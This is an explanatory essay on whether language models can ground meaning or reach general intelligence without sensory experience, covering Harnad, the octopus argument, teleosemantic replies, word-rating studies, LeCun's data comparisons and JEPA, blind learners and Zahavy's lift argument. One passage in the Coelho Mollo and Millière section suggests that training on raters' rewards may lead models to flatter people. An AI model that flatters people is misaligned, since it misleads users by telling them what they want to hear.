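Harnad and several co-authors made this precise in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). Let D(w) be the set of words in the definition of w, and let G be the set of words a reader already understands. The reader can then learn new words in rounds:

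R₀ = G

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ together with every word w for which D(w) ⊆ Rₙ

Each round adds the words whose definitions the reader can now follow. Suppose a dictionary has only four entries and, leaving aside small connecting words, defines "egg" using "hen", "hen" using "egg", "yolk" using "egg", and "custard" using "yolk". A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them. A reader who knows "egg" learns "hen" and "yolk" in the first round and "custard" in the second. Knowing only "custard" doesn't help, because "egg" and "hen" are defined only by each other. For the reader to learn the whole dictionary, G must contain at least one word from every such circle of definitions.

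In a 2016 analysis of real dictionaries, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and co-authors found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest. Harnad claims that people learn at least some words by some means other than definition, almost certainly by learning to pick out the things the words refer to. They can then learn many others from definitions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is, and then recognise the first one they see.

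Harnad also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A system passes T2 if no one can tell it from a person by corresponding with it in words, even over a lifetime. To pass T3, it must also be able to do what people can do with the things the words refer to. For example, T3 could require it to find the cracked egg in a box as well as discuss eggs. Harnad considers a system's symbols grounded if it has the abilities that T3 tests. He doesn't think grounding guarantees meaning, because he holds that understanding a word also feels like something.

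Harnad long suspected that only a system with T3 abilities could develop the capacity to pass T2. Nobody has tested a language model over a lifetime of correspondence, but models trained mainly on text now converse far better than one would have expected from his suspicion.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the problem for language models. They joined an argument that had been running on Twitter since 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate.

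Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how each castaway will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the other castaway describes a coconut catapult and asks for help building one, and later asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. They think the octopus could not help, because it has no idea what coconuts, bears or sticks are.

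The argument has three premises and a prediction:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of language (sounds or marks) and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. A language model's training data consist only of form.
3. No learner can work out the relation between form and intention from form alone.
4. A system that hasn't learned meaning will eventually give itself away when the conversation turns to something new.

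The argument that meaning depends on a speaker's intention has some force. If a friend writes "I'm at the bank", only her intention determines whether she means a financial bank or a riverbank. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* generalises from such cases, arguing that every expression has many possible interpretations, so its meaning always depends on the speaker's intentions and other attitudes, and that language models lack the necessary ones. But on other theories, a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other words. Part of knowing what "bachelor" means is knowing that a bachelor is unmarried, and a system could learn this from text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that such relations supply much of what matters in meaning. Their view works better for "bachelor" than for "egg", but it shows that Bender and Koller's definition already assumes much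 of what is in dispute.

The claim that the data contain only form was a fair description of many models in 2020, but not of most current ones, which also learn from people's ratings of their answers and often from images. Bender and Koller limited their argument to training on form alone, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover these models. Even plain text carries a lot of information about the world, because people tend to mention in the same passage things that occur together in the world, and to describe events in the order they happened.

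In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used GPT-3, a text-only model, to test how much a learner can recover from form. They showed it a few colour words paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours, and it gave good codes for other colour words. They also built small grids out of text characters and showed the model a few examples of words such as "left" and "right". It could then apply related words to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated all the directions. The colour codes might have been in its training data, but memory is a poor explanation for its success with the rotated grids.

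These experiments don't fully refute Bender and Koller, because the researchers supplied the examples that connected words to positions. Without those examples, a consistent description of a grid might fit its mirror image equally well. But GPT-3 had learned enough structure from text that a few connections could settle many others, much as knowing a few grounded words can make the rest of a dictionary understandable.

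The prediction about coconuts and bears has fared worst. When Bender and Koller gave similar questions to GPT-2, a 2019 model, its answers were useless, but current models can give sensible advice on both. One reason is that the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, while language models are trained on text about bears, levers and rope. The octopus's failure could therefore come from too little text as easily as from a lack of senses. A defender of the argument can reply that a better-trained octopus would fool the castaway and still mean nothing by its messages. That may be true, but the argument would then no longer predict what a system can do.

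### Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière discuss Harnad's problem as it applies to vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model uses for words. They argue that a vector can be about dogs even if the model has only ever processed text.

They first separate five things that researchers call grounding, which Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also sets out:

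| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system |
| Relational | A word and other words |
| Communicative | The understanding of two speakers, who make sure they mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of knowledge |

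Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding can solve the problem. They object that Harnad's solution, sensorimotor grounding, links one representation to another. If a system connects the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, we still need to know what makes the image about dogs. Harnad could answer that T3 requires more than a stored image, since the robot has to find and handle real dogs.

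Their account of referential grounding comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an internal state represents by its function. A state is about something if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing, through some chain of causes.
- It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Biology has examples of both conditions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and they exist because detecting edges was useful to earlier animals. Having a function makes mistakes possible. If one of these cells fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene, because it fails to do what evolution selected it to do.

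Language models meet the information condition indirectly. People see dogs and write about them, and developers train models on that writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people depend on similar chains. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it. A text-only model differs from us in degree, because it depends on people's reports for everything.

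The selection condition is harder to meet, because success at predicting the next word depends only on the text. Their main argument therefore relies on the later stage of training, in which developers reward helpful, harmless and accurate answers. If developers reward a model for saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, training strengthens the internal states that produced the answer, and it does so because the answer is true. Those states then acquire the function of tracking a fact about Australia.

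One objection is that raters reward what they believe to be true. A model selected this way might have states whose function is to track the raters' opinions, which would explain why models sometimes flatter people. The objection is weaker when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a model's code works when developers run it. Another philosopher, Jumbly Grindrod, finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training could determine whether a model's words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are not trying to explain why models are impressive. An impressive system might have no states that are about the world, even though a simple organism can have them.

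Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text is sometimes enough to give words meaning. A single situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its internal values came to encode which squares were empty and which belonged to each player. When researchers altered those values to turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which shows that it used the values to make its predictions. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas of ordinary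 language.

Because grounding depends on history on this account, an exact copy of a trained model that came about by pure chance would have no grounding, although it would give the same answers. Many people will find that hard to accept. It also means that referential grounding, in this sense, makes no difference to what a system can do at a given moment.

### Why adding a camera or a body may not help

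Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system needs neither extra senses nor a body for referential grounding, and that neither guarantees it. Language models can meet both conditions using text alone. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match photographs with captions, takes in images but probably doesn't meet the selection condition. Its training rewarded correct matches, which may not have given its internal states any function beyond matching.

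In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model broke an instruction such as fetching a drink into steps, and separate software moved the robot. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so directing a robot body also left the model's internal states exactly as grounded as before.

Newer robots come closer to what advocates of embodiment have in mind. In 2026 Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that developers now train models such as Google's Gemini Robotics on images, instructions and movements together. This training preserves some internal states because they help the robot succeed. If a state helps a robot pick up eggs without breaking them, there is a stronger case that it is about eggs than the robot provided for any state in SayCan's language model. So on this view a body can add to grounding, as long as training connects what happens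 to the body with the states that are supposed to represent the world.

The argument is still disputed. Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem remains unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on a summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière published online, objects that a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière would accept the example, because they say a system can have meaningful internal states without a mind, understanding or consciousness. More fundamentally, Stegemann rejects the assumption that causes and functions can explain meaning at all, and experiments on language models seem unlikely to settle that disagreement.

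### Text as a sense, and three other answers

Burnell and colleagues count text as a form of perception. The argument is roughly that a sense is a channel whose signals depend on the state of the world, and which a system uses to respond to the world. Light reaching the eye fits that description, and so do messages reaching a language model if they include customers' reports of broken eggs or a thermometer's readings written as numbers. The thermometer example shows that text can carry such signals without a person having to look at anything and describe it.

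If this is right, a text-only model in use isn't cut off from the world, although the information it receives is limited and often second-hand. One objection is that most text reaches the model after someone else has done the perceiving. A customer who writes "two are cracked" has looked into the box, told eggs from packaging and noticed the cracks. The model gets the result without being able to do any of this itself, though for many jobs the result is enough.

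Reto Gubelmann denies that the symbol grounding problem applies to language models. In a 2024 paper, he traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an inner language. Anyone who accepts that theory has to explain how the inner symbols get their meaning. Gubelmann argues that the meaning of words in a public language depends instead on the norms that govern how people use them. He sees no need to assume that a language model has an inner language of thought, so he concludes that the problem doesn't arise. If Gubelmann is right, we can find out whether a model has mastered a word by checking whether it uses the word properly. Perception would still matter to some uses of language, though, because using "egg" properly sometimes involves actual eggs, as when someone asks you to pass one.

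In *Language Writ Large* (2025), Harnad still says that ChatGPT does not understand, but adds that nobody understands how it does so much without understanding. He suggests that language has helpful regularities that become apparent only in enormous quantities of text. He also thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière miss the point. He argues that you can ground a new word indirectly, through other people's descriptions, only if you have grounded some of the words in those descriptions directly. Otherwise you are like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each definition leads only to more words you don't understand.

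Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to be discussing a different property from Harnad. They ask what makes an internal state be about eggs, while he asks whether the system itself can tell an egg from a golf ball. A text-only model could have states that are about eggs in their sense without being able to pick out an egg in Harnad's sense.

In a 2025 paper, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them, to compare how people and models arrive at claims that can be true or false. People can check a claim against the world, while a model depends on the connection people have already made between text and the world. One would expect such a system to do well where people have written a lot and the record is accurate,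 and worse where they have written little, which is easier to test than most claims about meaning.

### What models miss about a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 English words, including "flower" and "justice".

The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues used seven features from the first collection, which they call non-sensorimotor, and all eleven from the second.

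The researchers ran each of four models four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also learned from images. The models were given nearly the same instructions as the human raters. But a model asked how much it experienced something through the senses would answer that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it.

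The models' average ratings had correlations above 0.5 with people's on most of the non-sensorimotor features, where 1 would mean that they ranked the words in the same order. GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness. The correlations were significantly weaker for the senses and actions.

People also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether a model's ratings differed more from a person's than two people's ratings differed from each other. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model's ratings differed more.

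| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how words relate to one another across several features at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people rate pasta as more like noodles overall. By this measure, the two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on non-sensorimotor features, with correlations only about 0.02 lower, but their correlations on actions were about 0.21 lower. The Google models' correlations dropped by more than 0.2 on both the senses and actions. The models were most consistently weak on actions, such as how much people use their hands or torso in connection with a flower. The researchers suggest that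 people may seldom write about this, or that learning it may depend more on having a body.

To test whether training on images helped, the researchers measured how closely each feature was related to vision in the human ratings, then compared each image-trained model with the text-only model from the same company. Ratings tended to improve the most for the features most related to vision. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. Ratings for touch improved too, perhaps because both sight and touch give information about shape.

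But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough about either model to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion because DeepSeek-V3 had trouble with the same features. But if a text-only model can match GPT-4, better training on text may account for much of the improvement they associate with images.

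Some of the low scores may reflect trouble with the task itself rather than with concepts. PaLM 2, for example, failed to return ratings for many words, and its ratings for actions had almost no relation to people's. All four main models are also several generations old.

The test measures whether a model can predict what people report about their senses. A model could do that perfectly without being able to smell anything, just as a person with no sense of smell can know that roses have a strong scent. Developers could also train models on the ratings, and *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) presents a new Mandarin collection partly for that purpose. A model trained on it might score much higher without gaining a new sense, and Harnad would say it was no better grounded than before.

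### When missing grounding would matter

Neither Harnad's theory of meaning nor Coelho Mollo and Millière's predicts when machines will be able to do a job. A system could lack meaning in Harnad's sense and still answer complaints, prepare tax returns or explain how to build a catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model which often gets facts wrong can have grounded states, so a system could have meaning in their sense and be bad at all three tasks.

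Missing grounding would affect timelines only if it caused failures. Those failures should be concentrated in things that people perceive or do but rarely describe, persist as developers train on more and better text, and shrink when training includes the relevant sense or kind of movement. The weak ratings for actions fit the first prediction. DeepSeek-V3's results count somewhat against the other two, because they suggest that a text-only model can catch up with one trained on images. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the weak ratings led to mistakes in any practical task.

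A system would need sight or touch to do work that depends on information nobody has put into text, such as checking a box of eggs for cracks, even if every word it used had meaning for it.

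## Whether general intelligence can be learned without sensory experience

A system without sensory experience might still learn to reason and to know everyday facts, such as that dropped eggs break. Some researchers think it couldn't, because reasoning and common sense grow out of perception and action. If they are right, general intelligence can't develop without perception and action.

The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, then left to start AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round of funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

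### LeCun's comparison of a child and a language model

In late November 2026, a clip spread on X in which LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. 杨亮 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports the arithmetic behind the remark. The slides for a lecture that LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, gave at Brown University in April contain almost the same figures. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and each takes three bytes to store:

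20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumes that each carries one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

The text used to train a large language model would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. A child has still received more data through the senses, and LeCun concludes that AI has to learn from the real world.

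The figures were very different when LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, made the same comparison at Harvard.

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 90 TB |
| Bytes per second in each optic nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's total by age four | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Child's total divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

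The child's lead in data has shrunk from more than fiftyfold to almost nothing. If a four-year-old and a language model have had about the same amount of data, the amount can't explain why only the child understands the physical world. The child's data would have to contain something that the text lacks.

### How much a child sees

LeCun's new figure for the optic nerve is reasonable. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) estimates that a human retina sends data at about the rate of an Ethernet connection. According to Live Science, the researchers based this estimate on guinea pigs, whose retinas send about 875,000 bits a second through 100,000 cells. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, so it would send nearly 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, a second. *The restless brain* gives a much lower estimate of one million bits a second.

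But the optic nerve is only one place to measure. The table multiplies several published rates by 16,000 hours. The rates for the cones and behaviour come from *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, and those for the visual cortex and awareness come from *The restless brain*.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Cones (colour-sensitive cells) of one eye | 1.6 billion | 11,500 TB |
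| Both optic nerves, from the guinea pig recordings | 20 million | 144 TB |
| Both optic nerves, LeCun's figure | 16 million | 115 TB |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 7 TB |
| Main input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 72 GB |
| Conscious awareness | 100 at most | 0.7 GB |
| Human behaviour | 10 | 72 MB |

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) gives the lowest estimate of the rate. One of its examples is the game Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item from about a million (2²⁰), so a player who thinks of an item in a few seconds produces 20 bits in that time, or at most about 10 bits a second.

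None of these is the correct place to measure, since a child may well learn from signals that never reach awareness. But the totals differ by a factor of more than 100 million, depending on where the measurement is made. LeCun finds roughly equal amounts of text and visual data because he measures at the optic nerve. If he measured at the visual cortex, the amount of text would be more than a thousand times larger than the amount of visual data.

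Raw size is also a poor guide to how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. Text is redundant too, and a good language model can compress it to roughly a tenth of LeCun's figure, but a minute of reading is rarely as repetitive as a minute of looking at a wall. LeCun regards redundancy as an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns to predict. He is right, but that is a reason not to compare sources of data by their size in bytes.

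The comparison also leaves out what each learner starts with. A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution among animals that could see and move, while a language model typically starts from random numbers. But the model's text comes from people who had already looked at the world and picked out what was worth mentioning.

Finally, the argument is about systems trained only on text, but most leading models now also train on images, and often on sound and video. LeCun himself estimates that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group built at Meta, trained on more than a million hours of video, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is as much as 60 four-year-olds have seen in total while awake, yet the model understands far less about kitchens than any one of them does.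 This wouldn't surprise LeCun, who thinks that how a system learns matters as much as the data it learns from.

### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

A language model can give a probability for every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. In a conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that this is why predicting video pixel by pixel has worked badly. If someone drops a tray of eggs, we can predict that there will be broken eggs on the floor, but not where each splash of yolk will land. A network that has to predict every pixel tends to average the possibilities, which produces a blur.

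LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. In simplified form, a version that takes account of actions works like this:

sₜ = Enc(xₜ)

ŝₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

loss = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − Enc(xₜ₊₁)‖² + R

Here xₜ is the camera image at time t, and aₜ is the action taken then. The encoder, Enc, turns the image into a list of numbers, sₜ. The predictor, Pred, uses this list and the action to predict the next list, ŝₜ₊₁. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and the list the encoder produces from the next image. The encoder can leave out the splashes, since including them would only make prediction harder. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without tracking its molecules.

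The system could make perfect but useless predictions by giving every image the same summary. LeCun calls this collapse, and the term R prevents it by penalising summaries that carry too little information.

A system whose predictor takes account of actions has a world model and can plan. It predicts where several sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun thinks babies build such a model partly by experiment. Eight-month-olds in high chairs repeatedly throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall, and by ten months they have learned that unsupported objects drop.

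In Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AI has used world models since the 1950s. He called planning with a single, uniform model hopeless, because nobody could plan a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations. People instead plan at many levels of detail. LeCun agrees, and his slides give the example of a trip from New York to Paris, where going to the airport is planned at one level and getting a taxi at a lower one. He presents this as a long-term vision, and his slides end with the question of whether a hierarchy of JEPAs could model any complex system.

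The existing results are more modest. Most of those LeCun lists for AMI Labs come from projects its staff did elsewhere, many at Meta. The one most relevant to common sense is a 2025 study by Quentin Garrido and co-authors, which tested an earlier version of V-JEPA on pairs of videos. One video in each pair showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing while hidden behind a screen. If the model had learned that objects persist, its predictions should be less accurate for the impossible video. Comparing the prediction errors identified the impossible video 98% of the time on one standard test. Models that predicted pixels and multimodal language models of that period both did much worse.

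This result supports LeCun's view that predicting summaries teaches more about the physical world than predicting pixels. The model only watched videos, so the result doesn't support the idea that a system has to act to learn such things. A version trained on a week of video still did better than chance.

### What text can teach about pictures

A more surprising result from AMI Labs comes from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, in which Balestriero and LeCun (2026) examine whether a network trained only on text and one trained only on images represent the same things as similar. One test uses 1,024 pictures, each with an accompanying text. For each pair, they find the ten texts that the text network represents as most similar to the pair's text and the ten pictures that the image network represents as most similar to its picture. They then measure how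 many pairs the two lists have in common.

The large language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154, where 1 is perfect agreement. A JEPA with less than 1/600 as many parameters, trained only on text that accompanies pictures on the web, scored 0.184.

The small network, a JEPA, did better because Balestriero and LeCun trained it to give similar summaries to two differently worded descriptions of the same scene. This teaches it to ignore the wording. A language model learns to connect the beginning of a document with what follows, which also rewards it for tracking the author's style. On the same collection of texts, the JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to reach about the score that next-word prediction reached with 900 million.

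They also proved a theorem about an idealised version of this training. Let z be a state of the world, g a way of presenting it (as a picture, say, or a text), and f the network trained on that kind of presentation. Then

f(g(z)) = Q h(z),

where h is the same for every kind of presentation and Q is a rotation. The text network and the image network would thus arrive at the same map of the world, turned to face different ways. The proof assumes that each presentation fully determines the state of the world, and no caption does that for a photograph.

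Researchers can even find the rotation without any matching pictures and texts, by comparing only the shapes of the two maps. Balestriero and LeCun used this method to sort photographs into 100 categories. The correct category was among the system's top five 64% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a JEPA trained on Wikipedia text matched an image network more closely than language models of up to 284 billion parameters did.

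These results support LeCun's argument against language models, since next-word prediction seems to be a slow way to learn what the world is like. But they also weaken his argument against text, because text evidently contains a good deal of the structure of the visible world, and a network can recover some of it without seeing anything.

But a score of 0.184 means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours match. Knowing which scenes are alike is also different from knowing what will happen if you tip the tray. The theorem does not cover predictions that depend on an action, which LeCun considers the most important.

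### What people born blind know

People born blind learn to reason, which is a problem for an argument that relies so heavily on vision. Brodsky quotes LeCun's reply that "for blind children, it's touch".

LeCun's own method of counting makes that answer look weak. Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal estimated in 2020 that about 230,000 nerve fibres serve touch across the whole skin. The two auditory nerves have roughly 60,000 more. At one byte a second each, these fibres would deliver about 17 terabytes in 16,000 hours. This figure is rough because touch and hearing may not send data at the same rate as vision. But it is less than a third of even the smaller estimate for a language model's text. Since blind four-year-olds still talk, reason and know that cups fall, the amount of sensory data can't be what matters most.

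Blind people also understand things that only sight can reveal directly, such as colour. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and co-authors found that adults born blind were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. These results are almost the reverse of what John Locke thought, which was that a person born blind could memorise facts about colour but never really understand it.

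An earlier study by the same group suggests how this might happen. Blind and sighted adults sorted animals by features such as size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed least on colour, even though sighted people find it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. They seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

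A text-only model might do the same, since this kind of inference depends on general knowledge that people write down. But blind people have other senses and a human brain, so their success doesn't show that a text-only model could succeed.

### Deaf-blind people, touch and movement

People who can neither see nor hear seem to provide a harder test. In 2021, Blaise Agüera y Arcas cited the education of deaf-blind children, including Helen Keller, to argue that language can make up for missing senses. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev reply in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* with a cautionary tale from the Soviet Union.

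In the 1970s, four students from a school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk studied psychology at Moscow State University. All four graduated, and two later defended dissertations. They had all learned to speak before losing their sight and hearing. Two still had some hearing, and the other two could see well enough to cross the city alone on public transport. Official accounts nonetheless described them as deaf and blind from birth, and as having had no mental life until their teachers gave them one. The details about their speech, hearing and sight come from Dubrovsky, a leading critic of the official account at the time. He is not a neutral witness, but these facts can be checked.

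Keller's case is better evidence but also imperfect, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old and her teacher communicated with her by spelling words into her hand. Efimov and colleagues stress that deaf-blind people still rely on touch and gesture after mastering language.

No known person has learned language without any senses, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because language has to reach a person through a sense. The human evidence therefore can't show whether touch and movement are necessary for general intelligence.

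Some evidence suggests that movement matters less for reasoning than for physical skill. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around the drum and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kitten in the basket later failed to stretch out its paws when someone lowered it towards a table, but it recovered after two days of moving freely. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy never walk unaided, yet their intelligence is typically normal. They can still use their hands and eyes, however, so their case doesn't show that intelligence can develop without movement or sensory experience.

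### Spiegel's case against adding senses one at a time

Benjamin Spiegel argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, that giving language models more senses, as some people would in answer to LeCun, won't produce general intelligence. He thinks any complete definition of AGI must include physical problems such as untying a knot, repairing a car or preparing food. A system might predict text about these tasks very well by learning rules about words, without having a model of the physical world.

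Spiegel doesn't think Othello-GPT, a network that learned to represent an Othello board from lists of moves, shows that language models learn the kind of world model that matters. His reason is that you can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but you can't wash dishes that way. Moves in Othello are already symbols, whereas a description of dishwashing leaves out most of what someone washing dishes has to deal with.

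Spiegel objects that multimodal models divide intelligence in the wrong place, because developers treat text, images and actions as separate kinds of data and then join them. A person uses the same understanding of an egg to recognise it, talk about it and crack it. Spiegel would have one perception system handle both text and images, and one action system both write and move objects. Any specialisation would then develop through interaction with the world.

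Spiegel defines general intelligence as requiring the ability to untie knots, but that doesn't show that a system needs a body to reason. His claim about design is more interesting, and developers can test it. Models that learn from images, instructions and robot movements together already partly match the design he wants. If they are no better at physical reasoning than models with separately trained parts, that would be evidence against his claim.

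### Zahavy and Einstein's lift

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that the lack of a body limits even theoretical science. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a letter in which Einstein described how discovery works. In Einstein's account, scientists make an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, then use logic to deduce conclusions they can test.

Zahavy connects this to three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

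- Deduction draws conclusions that must follow. If every egg in the box is cracked and this egg is from the box, it is cracked.
- Induction generalises from cases. The last 20 boxes from this shop had a cracked egg, so the next one probably will too.
- Abduction proposes an explanation. The bottom of the box is wet, so an egg has probably broken.

Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also thinks they can manage ordinary abduction, choosing among known explanations as a doctor does. But he thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has put into words. He calls inventing such an explanation manipulative abduction, and this is the "jump" in his title.

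Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data extremely well, apart from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. AI systems learn by reducing errors, and here there was hardly any error to reduce. According to Zahavy, Einstein got his axioms by imagining physical experiences. A person falling freely would not feel their own weight. A physicist in a closed lift accelerating through space would feel the floor press against their feet, exactly as on Earth. Acceleration and gravity are therefore indistinguishable from inside the lift. A language model has never felt anything, so Zahavy concludes that it could not have come up with these axioms, although it could probably have derived the rest of the theory from them.

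The claim that there was no error to work on leaves out a contradiction that a system could find by reading. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light.

The experience of falling may also have mattered less than Zahavy thinks. Physicists already knew that an object's gravitational mass m_g, which determines how strongly gravity pulls it, equals its inertial mass mᵢ, which determines how hard it is to accelerate. In a gravitational field of strength g, an object's acceleration a satisfies

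mᵢ a = m_g g,

so a = g for every object. Everything in a falling lift therefore falls together, and the passenger's feet don't press on the floor. You can get this result from the equation without ever having fallen. What set Einstein apart was that he treated the equality as a clue to the nature of gravity. Having a body doesn't explain that, since his colleagues had bodies too. And some jumps seem to owe nothing to bodily feeling. Paul Dirac predicted antimatter because an equation of his had solutions that didn't fit any known particle.

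Zahavy proposes to give AI systems world models in which they can intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable and seeing what happens. He argues that a video generator isn't enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos. But a world model trained on everyday scenes would learn everyday physics, which is very nearly Newton's. It might help a system notice that falling feels like floating, but it could not reveal that gravity bends light by twice as much as Newton's theory suggests, because nothing in its training would depend on that difference.

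### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In 2024, LeCun's slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that language models are not good for. One of his reasons was that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun wrote that this could not be fixed without a major redesign.

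In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how primes are distributed. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), the model's six papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The model's main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

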